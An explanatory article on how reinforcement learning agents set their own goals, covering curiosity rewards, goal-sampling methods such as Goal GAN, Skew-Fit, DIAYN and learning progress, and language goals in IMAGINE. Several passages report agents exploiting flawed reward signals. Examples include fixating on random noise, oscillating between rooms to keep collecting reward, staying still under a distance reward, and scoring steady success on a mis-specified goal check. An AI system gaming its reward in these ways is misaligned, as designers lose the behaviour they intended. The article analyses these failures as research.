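# How reinforcement learning agents generate goals: curiosity and language

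## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generate a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, called the agent, might control a robot arm or a character in a video game. An engineer usually decides what earns a high score, and therefore what the agent tries to do. Some researchers build agents that generate their own goals. Such an agent picks an outcome, tries to bring it about, and scores its own attempt. Much of this work grew out of developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn. The aim is to build agents that learn many skills without anyone listing them in advance.

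Agents that generate goals often use curiosity, language, or both. Curiosity steers the agent towards what is new to it or what it is getting better at. Language lets the agent represent a goal as a sentence.

### From one reward to many goals

At each step, the agent observes the current state (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the position of a box), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), with later rewards usually counting somewhat less. The reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action, and the state that follows. An ordinary agent receives only the function's outputs for the steps it takes, but an agent that generates its own goals needs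 access to the function itself because it has to compute its own rewards.

In this scheme, the reward function alone defines the agent's purpose. Textbooks call this idea the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's unexamined assumptions. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues observe in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* that research on self-chosen goals also tends to assume that a reward function can adequately define any goal.

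An agent trained on a single fixed reward learns a single skill. A robot arm rewarded only for pushing a box to the left corner of a table doesn't learn to push it to the right corner. Multi-goal reinforcement learning replaces the single reward function with one for each goal and keeps the states, actions and physics the same. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), traces the idea back to 1993. Early systems learned each goal separately. In 2015, a design called Universal Value Function Approximators used a single neural network for all goals, with the goal as an extra input.

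### The two parts of a goal

Psychologists have defined a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. Colas and colleagues formalize this as a pair, g = (z, R). The vector z is the goal embedding, which represents the goal inside the agent. R is the goal-achievement function, which returns a reward based on whether, or to what extent, the agent has reached the goal. The agent needs z as an input to its policy and R to tell success from failure. An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it can represent.

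The simplest kind of goal is a set of coordinates. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box or a puck to a target. The embedding consists of the three coordinates of the target's position in space. The goal-achievement function returns 0 if the object is within a fixed distance of that position and −1 otherwise.

Image goals suit an agent that has only a camera and no list of coordinates. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, a method in which a neural network learns to compress each camera image into a short vector and to rebuild the image from it. The goal embedding is the vector for the image the agent should bring about. The reward is the negative distance between the vectors for the current image and the goal image, written −‖z − z_goal‖ in *Following Instructions by Imagining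 and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020), so it rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble the goal.

A goal can be a sentence, such as "grow any blue object". No single position or picture can represent this goal, because growing either a blue flower or a blue animal would satisfy it. The embedding is a vector that represents the sentence, and a network usually learns this vector together with the policy or the reward function. The goal-achievement function is a binary classifier that determines whether a state satisfies the sentence. Sentences can also express relations ("sort objects by size") or an order of events, such as opening one door after another.

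Target positions, goal images and sentences differ in how much of the world they specify. A target position specifies only three coordinates, and a sentence specifies only what it mentions. A goal image specifies everything the camera sees, including any irrelevant details that compression doesn't discard.

### One policy for every goal, and learning from misses

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and the current goal embedding as input and returns an action. The simplest design joins the two vectors end to end and feeds them to the network, while some later designs use the goal to rescale the state's features. Sharing one network across goals is useful in a continuous goal space like RIG's because, as Lintunen and colleagues point out, an agent that can already reach one goal may be able to reuse part of that behaviour for a nearby goal.

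An untrained agent almost never succeeds. If every miss earns a reward of −1, the agent learns nothing from thousands of failed attempts because they all earn the same reward. Hindsight relabelling lets it learn from these failures. Suppose the agent must slide a puck to the 50-centimetre mark on a long table and the puck stops at 70. The agent keeps the record of what it did, changes the goal from 50 to 70, and recomputes the reward. The same movements now count as a success, and the agent learns how to send a puck to 70. After enough misses at different places, it has learned a good deal about hitting any mark, including 50.

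The trick is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses. The same actions would have moved the puck the same way whatever the agent's goal. However, the trick requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from experience gathered under a different policy or goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent earns −1 per step until the row matches a random target. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit row has more than a quadrillion possible states. The method is still in use, and *GCHR* (2025) defines it in much the same way, with the pool of substitute goals consisting of whatever the agent reached from the current step to the end of the same attempt.

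Relabelling can only substitute goals that the agent has happened to reach, which limits its use for any agent meant to explore. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that when the goals of interest lie far from the starting state, the chance of reaching them by random behaviour falls off exponentially, and the agent goes on learning from its failures alone. Relabelling also requires a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. This is easy if the goal is a coordinate for an object such as a puck, since the agent can read off the object's position. Language goals are harder because they require a captioner, a program or model that describes in words what happened.

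### Curiosity with and without goals

In the robot-arm experiments, the training program rather than the agent picked the goals, drawing target positions at random from a range the researchers had fixed. An agent that picks its own goals needs some basis for choosing them, which intrinsic motivation can provide. Intrinsic motivation is a reward that the agent computes from novelty, surprise or its own progress, without a task reward from outside.

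In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan set out to clear up the confusion between "intrinsic" and "internal" motivation. A child who does homework because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. For a machine, they propose that a motivation is intrinsic when it depends on comparing pieces of information, for example to judge how novel or surprising something is, regardless of what those pieces mean. By this definition, seeking surprise is intrinsic, but seeking food to keep the body running is not, even though the signal arises inside the body.

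Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent based on how what happened compares with what it expected. In the simplest form, the agent predicts its next observation and receives a reward r = C · E, where E is the size of the prediction error and C is a constant. Other versions reward rare events, or predictions that improve with practice.

Competence-based motivation rewards an agent based on how the outcome of an attempt compares with a goal the agent set itself. Let d be the distance between the goal and the outcome at the end of an attempt. One of Oudeyer and Kaplan's formulas, r = C · (d_before − d_now), where C is a constant, rewards improvement since the agent last tried the same goal. If a robot arm missed by 30 centimetres last time and misses by 10 now, its reward is proportional to the 20-centimetre improvement. The arm gets no reward if it hits the target every time or keeps missing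 by the same distance. Later systems often use a related measure, learning progress, which tracks the change in the agent's success rate on a goal over recent practice.

Only the competence-based kind generates goals in the strict sense, because a goal is defined as a goal embedding paired with a reward function. An agent driven by prediction error has a reward function but no goal embedding, and its policy takes only the state as input. It drifts towards surprising places because actions that led to surprises were rewarded earlier, but it never represents an outcome that it could reach or fail to reach. Colas and colleagues write that such methods do not represent goals and that goals do not affect what the agent does. Recent work on agents built from language models keeps the distinction. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts curiosity rewards, which attach to individual actions,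 with agents that write out entire goals, and *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also treats curiosity rewards and self-generated goals as separate lines of research.

The distinction affects behaviour. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's account, being able to predict a situation is only loosely linked to being able to change it. A tide table, for example, lets people predict high water but not make it come sooner. The distinction also matters in the bit-flipping problem, where Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that an exploration bonus would not make the standard algorithm work, because beyond about 40 bits there are too many states to visit, however varied the agent's exploration. Learning becomes feasible when the agent treats each state it does reach as a goal. This is a toy problem, though, and novelty bonuses help a great deal in many environments.

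Agent57, an agent for playing Atari games, is a borderline case. At the start of each episode, it selects how heavily to weigh curiosity against the game's score. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues suggest that it could be, if one treats the weight as a goal embedding and counts the selection mechanism as part of the agent. This reading is consistent with their formalism but stretches the meaning of "goal", since a mixing weight does not describe an outcome that anyone could check. The example does show that whether an agent generates its own goals depends partly on what one counts as part of the agent.

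### The loop of an autotelic agent

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") chooses its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The survey by Colas and colleagues gives a general algorithm, which repeats six steps:

1. **Observe.** The agent reads the initial state.
2. **Sample a goal.** A sampling rule draws a goal embedding from the goal space, and may take the initial state into account.
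3. **Act.** The goal-conditioned policy runs for an episode, and the agent stores each step in memory.
4. **Relabel.** The agent draws a batch of stored steps and applies hindsight relabelling, so that some of them now carry a different goal.
5. **Compute the reward.** The goal-achievement function scores each step against the goal now attached to it.
6. **Update.** The agent improves its policy on the scored steps. It may also revise its goal embeddings, its goal-achievement function and its sampling rule.

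The environment supplies states and nothing more. Every reward in the loop comes from the agent's own goal-achievement function.

Besides its policy, an agent may have to learn four things: how to represent goals, which goals exist, which to sample, and when it has reached one. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it samples its own goals. For the simplest autotelic agents, an engineer supplies the other three, and only a few systems learn all four.

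Each of the four can go wrong separately. If RIG's compressor drops a small object from its vectors, the agent cannot represent any goal that involves that object. The agent may also count impossible goals among those it can choose. RIG draws practice goals from the range of vectors that its compressor has learned, and *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) identifies a basic flaw in this method, which assumes that the agent can get from any starting state to any state the vectors encode. Language goals have a similar problem, since a grammar that allows "grow red flower" may also allow the impossible "grow red lamp". A poor sampling rule spends practice time on goals that are trivial or hopeless. If the goal-achievement function is wrong, the agent will become good at something other than what its goal describes, while its own records show steady success.

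### How a goal is represented and who chooses it

The form a goal takes and the party that selects it can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | A person chooses the goal | The agent chooses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Not in language** | A target position for a box, in the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues | An image vector that RIG samples for practice |
| **In language** | "Put the cylinder in the drawer", as an instruction to a robot | "Grasp red door", which the IMAGINE agent selects from sentences it knows |

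"Language-defined" describes the bottom row, and "intrinsically motivated" describes the right-hand column, where the agent chooses its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The two properties are independent. RIG moves from the right column to the left without changing how it represents goals. During training, the agent samples its own goal images. At test time, a user supplies an image, which the same network compresses and the same policy tries to reach.

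The agent in the bottom right cell chooses its own goals but gets the language for them from someone else. IMAGINE, the system in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), learns from a simulated partner that comments on its behaviour, and turns a remark such as "you grasp red door" into the goal "grasp red door". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) makes clear that the partner never pushes the agent towards one goal over another.

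Some agents choose their goals more freely than others. RIG's agent samples goals at random, with no preference for novelty or progress, so it chooses them only in a weak sense. A curiosity signal would give it a basis for preferring some goals over others. Language-model agents can propose almost anything they can phrase, but *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that the implementation and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) still constrain them, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". A person wrote that prompt, and a person also wrote the grammar that lets an agent consider growing a lamp.

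## How does curiosity produce goals without language?

Curiosity can serve as a direct reward for surprise or novelty, or as a rule for choosing explicit goals, which may be positions, images or numbered skills. Most methods of both kinds date from 2017 to 2021, and researchers still build on several of them.

### Rewards for surprise and novelty

A curiosity reward is usually added to the task reward. The agent learns from the sum r = r_ext + β·r_int, where r_ext is the task reward, r_int is the curiosity reward and β sets the weight of r_int. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, r_ext is zero for most of training, so the agent has to learn almost entirely from r_int.

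The original choice for r_int was prediction error. The agent can compute it by predicting every pixel of its next camera image, but most pixels have nothing to do with what the agent does. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict each leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching them.

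Their remedy is to predict features instead of pixels. An encoder φ compresses each state into a vector, and it learns to do so through a side task: given the states before and after an action, guess the action. The leaves don't help with that guess, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. A second network then takes φ(s_t) and the action and predicts the next feature vector, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The reward is the squared error, scaled by a constant η:

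r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

With only this reward and no points from the game, the agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) extends the test to 54 environments. Agents with the learned features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they never saw the points. They also learned to avoid dying without any penalty for death, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore earned them little reward. An observer might well say such an agent has the goal of staying alive, although it represents no goals.

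Random network distillation replaces the prediction of the future with an arbitrary puzzle about the present. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the observations the agent collects, and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the predictor's error:

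r_int = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The predictor's error is useful even though the target's output has no meaning in itself. Neural networks do better on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error indicates an observation unlike those the agent has met. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of a second digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of those examples rose.

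The hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. An agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a curiosity bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. The average human score was 4,753. On *Pitfall!*, where rewards are even sparser, none of these agents found any rewards.

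The method handles short-term choices better than long plans. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, but the bonus for doing so was too small to make up for the points the agent gave up. The bonus also fades because the predictor eventually becomes accurate everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback and adds that the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network.

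State-entropy methods reward the agent for spreading its visits evenly. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log p(s)

and it is highest when the agent visits every state equally often. Since H(S) is the average of −log p(s), the matching reward for a single step is r_int = −log p(s_t). A state that takes up half the agent's time earns about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and one that takes up a thousandth earns about 6.9. With camera images the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to estimate p(s) with a learned model.

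NovelD rewards the step from familiar ground to unfamiliar ground. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, give its formula as

r_int = max(N(s_t) − α·N(s_{t−1}), 0) · 1[N_e(s_t) = 1]

Here N(s) is the novelty of a state, which NovelD measures with random network distillation, and α is a scaling constant. N_e counts visits within the current episode, so the last factor is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards. If α = 0.5, an agent that steps from a corridor with novelty 1 into a room with novelty 4 receives a reward of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Going back would give 1 − 2 = −1, which the formula raises to 0, so retreating carries no penalty. The largest rewards therefore lie along the border of what the agent has explored. Mu and colleagues also built L-NovelD, which adds the novelty of a verbal description.

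### The noisy TV problem

A well-known problem with rewarding prediction error is that the agent keeps getting reward from random noise, such as television static, which it can never learn to predict. If the agent watches a fair coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. The agent gets no reward from a corridor it has learned to predict, so it gets more from watching the coin.

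Researchers had noticed by 1991 that random events can distract curious agents, though mostly as a thought experiment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* describes a test in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Agents driven by prediction error usually learned to reach the reward. When the maze had a television and the agents could change its channel at random, they learned drastically more slowly, though some still reached the reward after long training.

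The failure also occurs without a television. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Burda and colleagues found that the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so it kept receiving reward there.

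Learned features only partly prevent random noise from distracting a curious agent. The encoder of Pathak and colleagues ignores whatever the agent's actions don't affect, such as static on a distant screen. If the agent has a remote control, however, its actions do affect the picture, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the method then fails.

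Random network distillation avoids the coin-toss form of the problem, because the target's output is a fixed function of what the agent sees now. But a screen that keeps showing new pictures still gives the predictor inputs unlike any it has trained on. Visit counts and state entropy have the same weakness, since each frame of static looks like a new state. NovelD's last factor gives some protection when N_e counts map positions, as in the grid worlds of Mu and colleagues. An agent that stands still in front of the screen can then collect the reward only once per episode.

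A more direct remedy is to reward improvement in prediction rather than error, an idea that also goes back to 1991. For a long time it was too expensive to compute with large networks. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, make it cheaper with a second network that estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update:

r_int = (expected error before the update) − (actual error now)

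Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. For static the two are about equal, so the reward is close to zero from early on.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited:

| Curiosity signal | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
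|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced exploration the least in agents rewarded for improvement. Without noise, these agents explored less than agents using two of the other methods, so a designer who knows the environment is predictable has less reason to reward improvement. Each average comes from five runs, and the results vary a good deal between runs.

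### From novelty to chosen goals

An agent that has learned to seek novelty is hard to use. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, point out that the agent's policy visits new states but soon forgets them as other states become more novel. Maximising H(S), the entropy of the states visited, also produces a policy that is hard to use, because it explores but can't be directed to a particular state.

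Their answer is to have the agent set itself goals. Let G be the goal the agent picks and S the state where it ends up. They propose maximising the mutual information between the two, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

H(G) is large when the goals are varied, and H(G | S) is small when the agent reliably reaches its goals, because the final state then leaves little doubt about which goal it was pursuing. The agent should therefore set diverse goals and learn to achieve them. Hindsight relabelling and goal-conditioned policies help it learn to achieve goals, but it still needs a way to choose them.

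### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A goal the agent always reaches has little left to teach it, and a goal it never reaches gives it no successes to learn from. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train the agent on the goals in between. Their method, Goal GAN, looks for goals with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 under the current policy, and repeats the following steps:

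1. Assemble a batch of goals, two thirds from a generator network and one third from a store of earlier goals. The earlier goals keep the agent from forgetting old skills.
2. Train the policy on the batch.
3. Measure the agent's success rate on each goal, and label the goal according to whether the rate falls between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. Update the generator with the help of a discriminator, a network that learns to separate suitable goals from unsuitable and generated ones. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator can't reject.

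Florensa and colleagues report much the same results for any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75.

In a maze with several branching paths, a simulated point could reach 1.4% of the possible goals after one round of training, 53% after ten and 98% after a hundred. The generated goals moved outwards through the maze as the agent improved. With a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, only about 20% of the generated goals were of suitable difficulty at any time, but the robot still learned faster than it did with uniformly sampled goals.

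Success rates can mislead when the environment is random, just as random pixels do in the noisy TV problem. If a goal depends on a coin landing heads, the agent reaches it half the time. Its success rate therefore stays in the middle of the band, although Colas and colleagues observe that the agent can learn nothing more from the goal.

### Rare states from a learned image model

Goal GAN's goals in these experiments were coordinates. RIG needs only a camera and samples goal images from a compression network, but its goals reflect what the agent has already seen. If a robot has spent most of its time in front of a closed door, most of its goal images will show a closed door.

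Skew-Fit corrects the imbalance. It uses the image model to estimate the probability q(s) of each stored image, and gives each image the weight

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0

so that rare images count for more. It then retrains the model on the reweighted images and samples new goals from it. Suppose 90% of a robot's images show the door closed, 9% show it ajar and 1% show it wide open. With α = −1 the weights exactly cancel the frequencies, and each kind of image makes up a third of the new training set. With α = −0.5 the shares are about 70%, 22% and 7%. The milder setting is safer when the estimates of q are poor. Under certain conditions, Pong and colleagues prove, repeating the procedure leads to a uniform distribution over all the valid states, even though the agent has no list of them at the start.

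The researchers tested Skew-Fit on a real robot arm facing a door, with no task reward and no human-set goals. With RIG alone, the robot only began to open the door after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. In a simulated ball-lifting task, the robot lifted the ball at a nearly constant rate throughout training with most methods, but with Skew-Fit, after a few accidental lifts, it set more goals with the ball in the air and practised them.

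Rarity is a crude guide to what is worth practising, because a flickering screen in the camera's view would make many images rare without giving the robot anything to learn. Colas and colleagues mention a later proposal to steer this kind of sampling towards parts of the scene that the agent can control.

### Skills that an observer network can tell apart

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", starts from arbitrary labels. At the beginning of an episode the agent draws a label z, say a number from 1 to 10, and its policy takes the label as input. A discriminator network looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the label. The agent's reward is

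r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely labels p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator can only guess, q is also 0.1 and the reward is zero. If it is 90% sure of the right label, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2.

At first the ten behaviours look alike. Small accidental differences let the discriminator begin to tell them apart, and the reward then favours larger differences. The skills diverge until label 3 might mean running forwards and label 7 rolling over. This is the mutual-information objective of Pong and colleagues, with labels in place of goal states. In the goal pair, z is the embedding and the discriminator supplies the goal-achievement function. Colas and colleagues therefore count such methods as fully autotelic, even though the papers that introduced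 them rarely mention goals.

A DIAYN skill label gets its meaning only during training, so a user has to watch all ten skills to find out whether any of them opens a door, and perhaps none does. A RIG user can instead give the agent a picture of an open door.

### A teacher that raises the bar

AMIGo (Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals) splits the agent in two. A teacher network looks at the starting state and proposes a target square on a grid, and a student network tries to get there. The student earns a reward of 1 for arriving. As Mu and colleagues describe it, the teacher's reward depends on how long the student took compared with a threshold t\*:

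- +α if the student reached the goal in more than t\* steps
- −β if the student reached it sooner, or never reached it

The threshold t\* goes up by one step each time the student completes ten goals in a row that meet it, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose t\* is 8. The teacher gains α if the student takes 12 steps to reach a goal. It loses β if the student takes only 5, or if the goal is a square behind a locked door that the student can't open. The teacher therefore has to keep finding harder goals that the student can still reach. It also receives the task reward whenever the student earns it, which draws its proposals towards the task.

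The rule measures how long an attempt takes, not how much the student learned from it. If the student can already reach a distant square every time in 30 steps, the teacher keeps earning its reward for that square until t\* reaches 30. Mu and colleagues later replaced the grid squares with phrases in a version called L-AMIGo.

### Learning progress

A goal can be rare, difficult or slow to reach without the agent getting any better at it. Learning progress measures the improvement itself. For a goal g, it is the change in the agent's success rate between an earlier and a more recent batch of attempts:

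LP(g) = SR_recent(g) − SR_earlier(g)

Agents generally use the absolute value of learning progress, |LP|, to choose goals. Colas and colleagues explain that agents then also practice goals whose success rate is falling, which helps when the agent has begun to forget a skill or the environment has changed.

An agent with three goals might pick each one with a probability proportional to its absolute learning progress (|LP|), the size of the change in the agent's success rate on that goal. Suppose the success rate went from 0.95 to 0.96 on goal A, which the agent has mastered, and from 0.20 to 0.45 on goal B, which it is still learning, but stayed at 0 on goal C, which is impossible. The learning progress is then 0.01 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, a total of 0.26. The agent picks A with probability 0.01/0.26, or about 4%, and B with probability 0.25/0.26, or about 96%, and never picks C.

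A novelty rule needs visit counts. Suppose the agent has achieved goal A 999 times, B 49 times and C never. If it weights each goal by 1/(n + 1), where n is the count, the weights are 0.001 for A, 0.02 for B and 1 for C. An intermediate-difficulty rule with Goal GAN's limits uses only the current success rates, which are 0.96 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C.

| Goal | Success rate | Learning progress | Chance under learning progress | Chance under novelty | Chance under intermediate difficulty |
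|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mastered | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| B, improving | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.25 | 96% | 2% | 100% |
| C, impossible | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0% | 98% | 0% |

Under the novelty rule, the agent spends nearly all its practice on C, the impossible goal, because an outcome that never happens is the most novel. This depends on C being in the goal space. Skew-Fit samples goals from images the agent has seen, so C would never come up, and the same weights would give B about 95% of the practice.

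Learning progress and intermediate difficulty give almost the same results for these three goals. They differ on a goal that the agent reaches by pure chance half the time. Its true learning progress is 0, but its success rate of 0.5 is in the middle of the difficulty band, so an agent using Goal GAN's rule would practise it as often as B. The two measures also differ on a goal whose success rate has just risen from 0.02 to 0.08. The agent is making progress on it, but the difficulty rule excludes it because 0.08 is below the lower limit.

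An agent that exactly follows the percentages for learning progress would never try C again, so it would never find out if C became possible, for instance after the agent learned to open a door. One fix is to choose the goal at random in some attempts. If 20% of attempts are spread evenly over the three goals, the probabilities become about 10% for A, 84% for B and 7% for C.

A bigger difficulty is measuring progress, because an agent has to estimate its success rates from individual successes and failures. For the pure-chance goal, the success rates in two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 0.13 on average through luck alone, which is half the real progress on B. Larger batches reduce the error but make the agent slower to notice change. Many systems therefore group goals into modules, such as one for each object, and measure progress for the whole module. This works less well when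 a goal space is large and has no obvious groups. MAGELLAN, a later method for language goals, addresses this problem by learning to predict progress.

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, used learning progress to choose goals for agents in simulation and for a real humanoid robot. Each object had its own goal space, and some objects were distractors that the robot couldn't control. Agents that explored many objects learned to control a chosen object far more efficiently than agents that practised on that object alone, because skills with one object, such as a tool, let them control others. The order of practice that emerged was about as efficient as a curriculum designed by experts.

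Not every comparison favours learning progress. Florensa and colleagues adapted SAGG-RIAC, an older method that selects regions of the goal space by learning progress, to their mazes, and Goal GAN learned faster. They attributed this to how SAGG-RIAC divides the space, which increasingly concentrated practice in regions it had already divided finely. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of estimating learning progress than against using learning progress to choose goals.

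### What each method depends on

None of these methods starts from nothing. Each one relies on something the designer provides or on a property of the environment.

| Method | What it rewards or selects | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | States the agent predicted badly | Features that leave out irrelevant change |
| Random network distillation | Observations unlike earlier ones | Inputs on a consistent scale, and little endless novelty |
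| State entropy | Improbable states | A good estimate of each state's probability |
| NovelD | Steps from familiar to unfamiliar states | A way to recognise a state on a return visit |
| Goal GAN | Goals with a success rate of 0.1 to 0.9 | A hand-made goal space, a test of success and repeated attempts |
| RIG and Skew-Fit | Images from a learned model, with rare ones favoured in Skew-Fit | A distance between compressed images |
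| DIAYN | Behaviours that a discriminator can tell apart | A set of labels fixed in advance |
| AMIGo | Targets that take longer than the threshold | A hand-made grid of target positions |
| Learning progress | Goals with a changing success rate | Repeated, comparable attempts, and often hand-made groups of goals |

A hand-made goal space makes learning easier because its designers decide in advance what matters. Florensa and colleagues described the four-legged robot's goals by two coordinates, reducing a state of 41 numbers to the two they cared about, so the robot could become expert at reaching places but could never set itself the goal of standing on two legs.

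Distances cause trouble when a nearby goal takes many steps to reach. In a U-shaped maze, for example, a goal may be close in a straight line but behind a wall that the robot has to go around. When Florensa and colleagues rewarded their robot for a short straight-line distance to the goal, it learned to stay still. Their method, Goal GAN, needs only a yes-or-no test of success, although in these experiments the test was whether the robot had come within a set distance of the goal. Distances between compressed images are harder to check, because nobody chose what the dimensions mean. Some researchers have replaced these distances with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two states.

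Attempts are easy to repeat in a simulator, which can return to the same starting state millions of times. Outside a simulator, a success rate of 0.45 is informative only if the attempts began in similar conditions. A robot that breaks a cup can't repeat the task with that cup, so it can't measure its learning progress on it.

### Which methods are still in use

Random network distillation has lasted particularly well. NovelD uses it as its novelty measure, and Hou and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2025, along with prediction error in learned features and disagreement among predictors. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the pair of networks but draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, to make the bonus more consistent. In 2026 researchers were still comparing intrinsic motivations, now as ways to gather data for world models,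 which are learned simulators of an environment.

MAGELLAN applies learning progress, one of the rules for choosing goals, to agents that use language. Recent work also still builds on RIG's practice of sampling goals from an image model, which *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* tried to fix in 2025.

### Why goals from past experience rarely go beyond it

RIG, Skew-Fit and Goal GAN all train a generative model of goals on states the agent has already visited. Such a model learns to give high probability to its training examples and to things that resemble them. If no image in a robot's memory shows an open drawer, nothing in the training leads the model to produce one, so the robot never practises opening the drawer and no such image enters its memory. Colas and colleagues write that, in the space of goal embeddings, the agent can sample only goals that lie between those it has already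 encountered.

Pong and colleagues show how strong the effect is in a simulated world of four rooms, 11 units on a side, with an agent that reaches its goals almost perfectly. When the agent sampled goals uniformly from its past experience, most of them stayed close to the starting point. Skew-Fit spread the goals over all four rooms by making use of small errors. The agent missed each goal by a fraction of a unit, and some of the misses landed just outside familiar territory. The reweighting turned these rare states into the next goals, so the goals gradually moved outwards.

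Reweighting past states works when new states are close to old ones. If a drawer opens only after a robot presses a button somewhere else, no series of gradually closer states leads to the open drawer, and a robot that has never pressed the button has no useful states to reweight. Colas and colleagues see language as a way past this limit, because an agent can combine words from goals it knows into a goal it has never seen achieved. For example, an agent that has grasped a red door and grown a blue flower can form the goal "grasp blue door" from words it knows, even though it has no image of a blue door to sample.

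## How does a sentence become a goal an agent can pursue and check?

Before an agent can practise a goal it has made up, such as "grasp blue door", it needs an embedding of the sentence, a policy whose actions depend on that embedding, and a goal-achievement function that detects when the sentence has come true. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, call this grounding.

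### From a sentence to a reward

IMAGINE has a separate part for each step, which makes it easy to follow one sentence, "grow red plant", from start to finish. Its agent is a hand in a two-dimensional world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position, and whether the hand is holding it. These inputs don't include that a cactus is a plant, so the agent has to learn the category from how sentences use the word. Plants grow when the hand brings them water, and animals grow with either food or water.

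In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, the agent turns a simulated partner's remarks into goals. It also writes new goals by swapping words in sentences it knows. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ by one word, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp red plant", it can form "grow red plant", even though the partner never mentions growing a plant.

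A network then processes the sentence word by word and turns it into an embedding of 100 numbers. It learns jointly with the success classifier, so "red" comes to represent whatever distinguishes the scenes that the partner describes as red.

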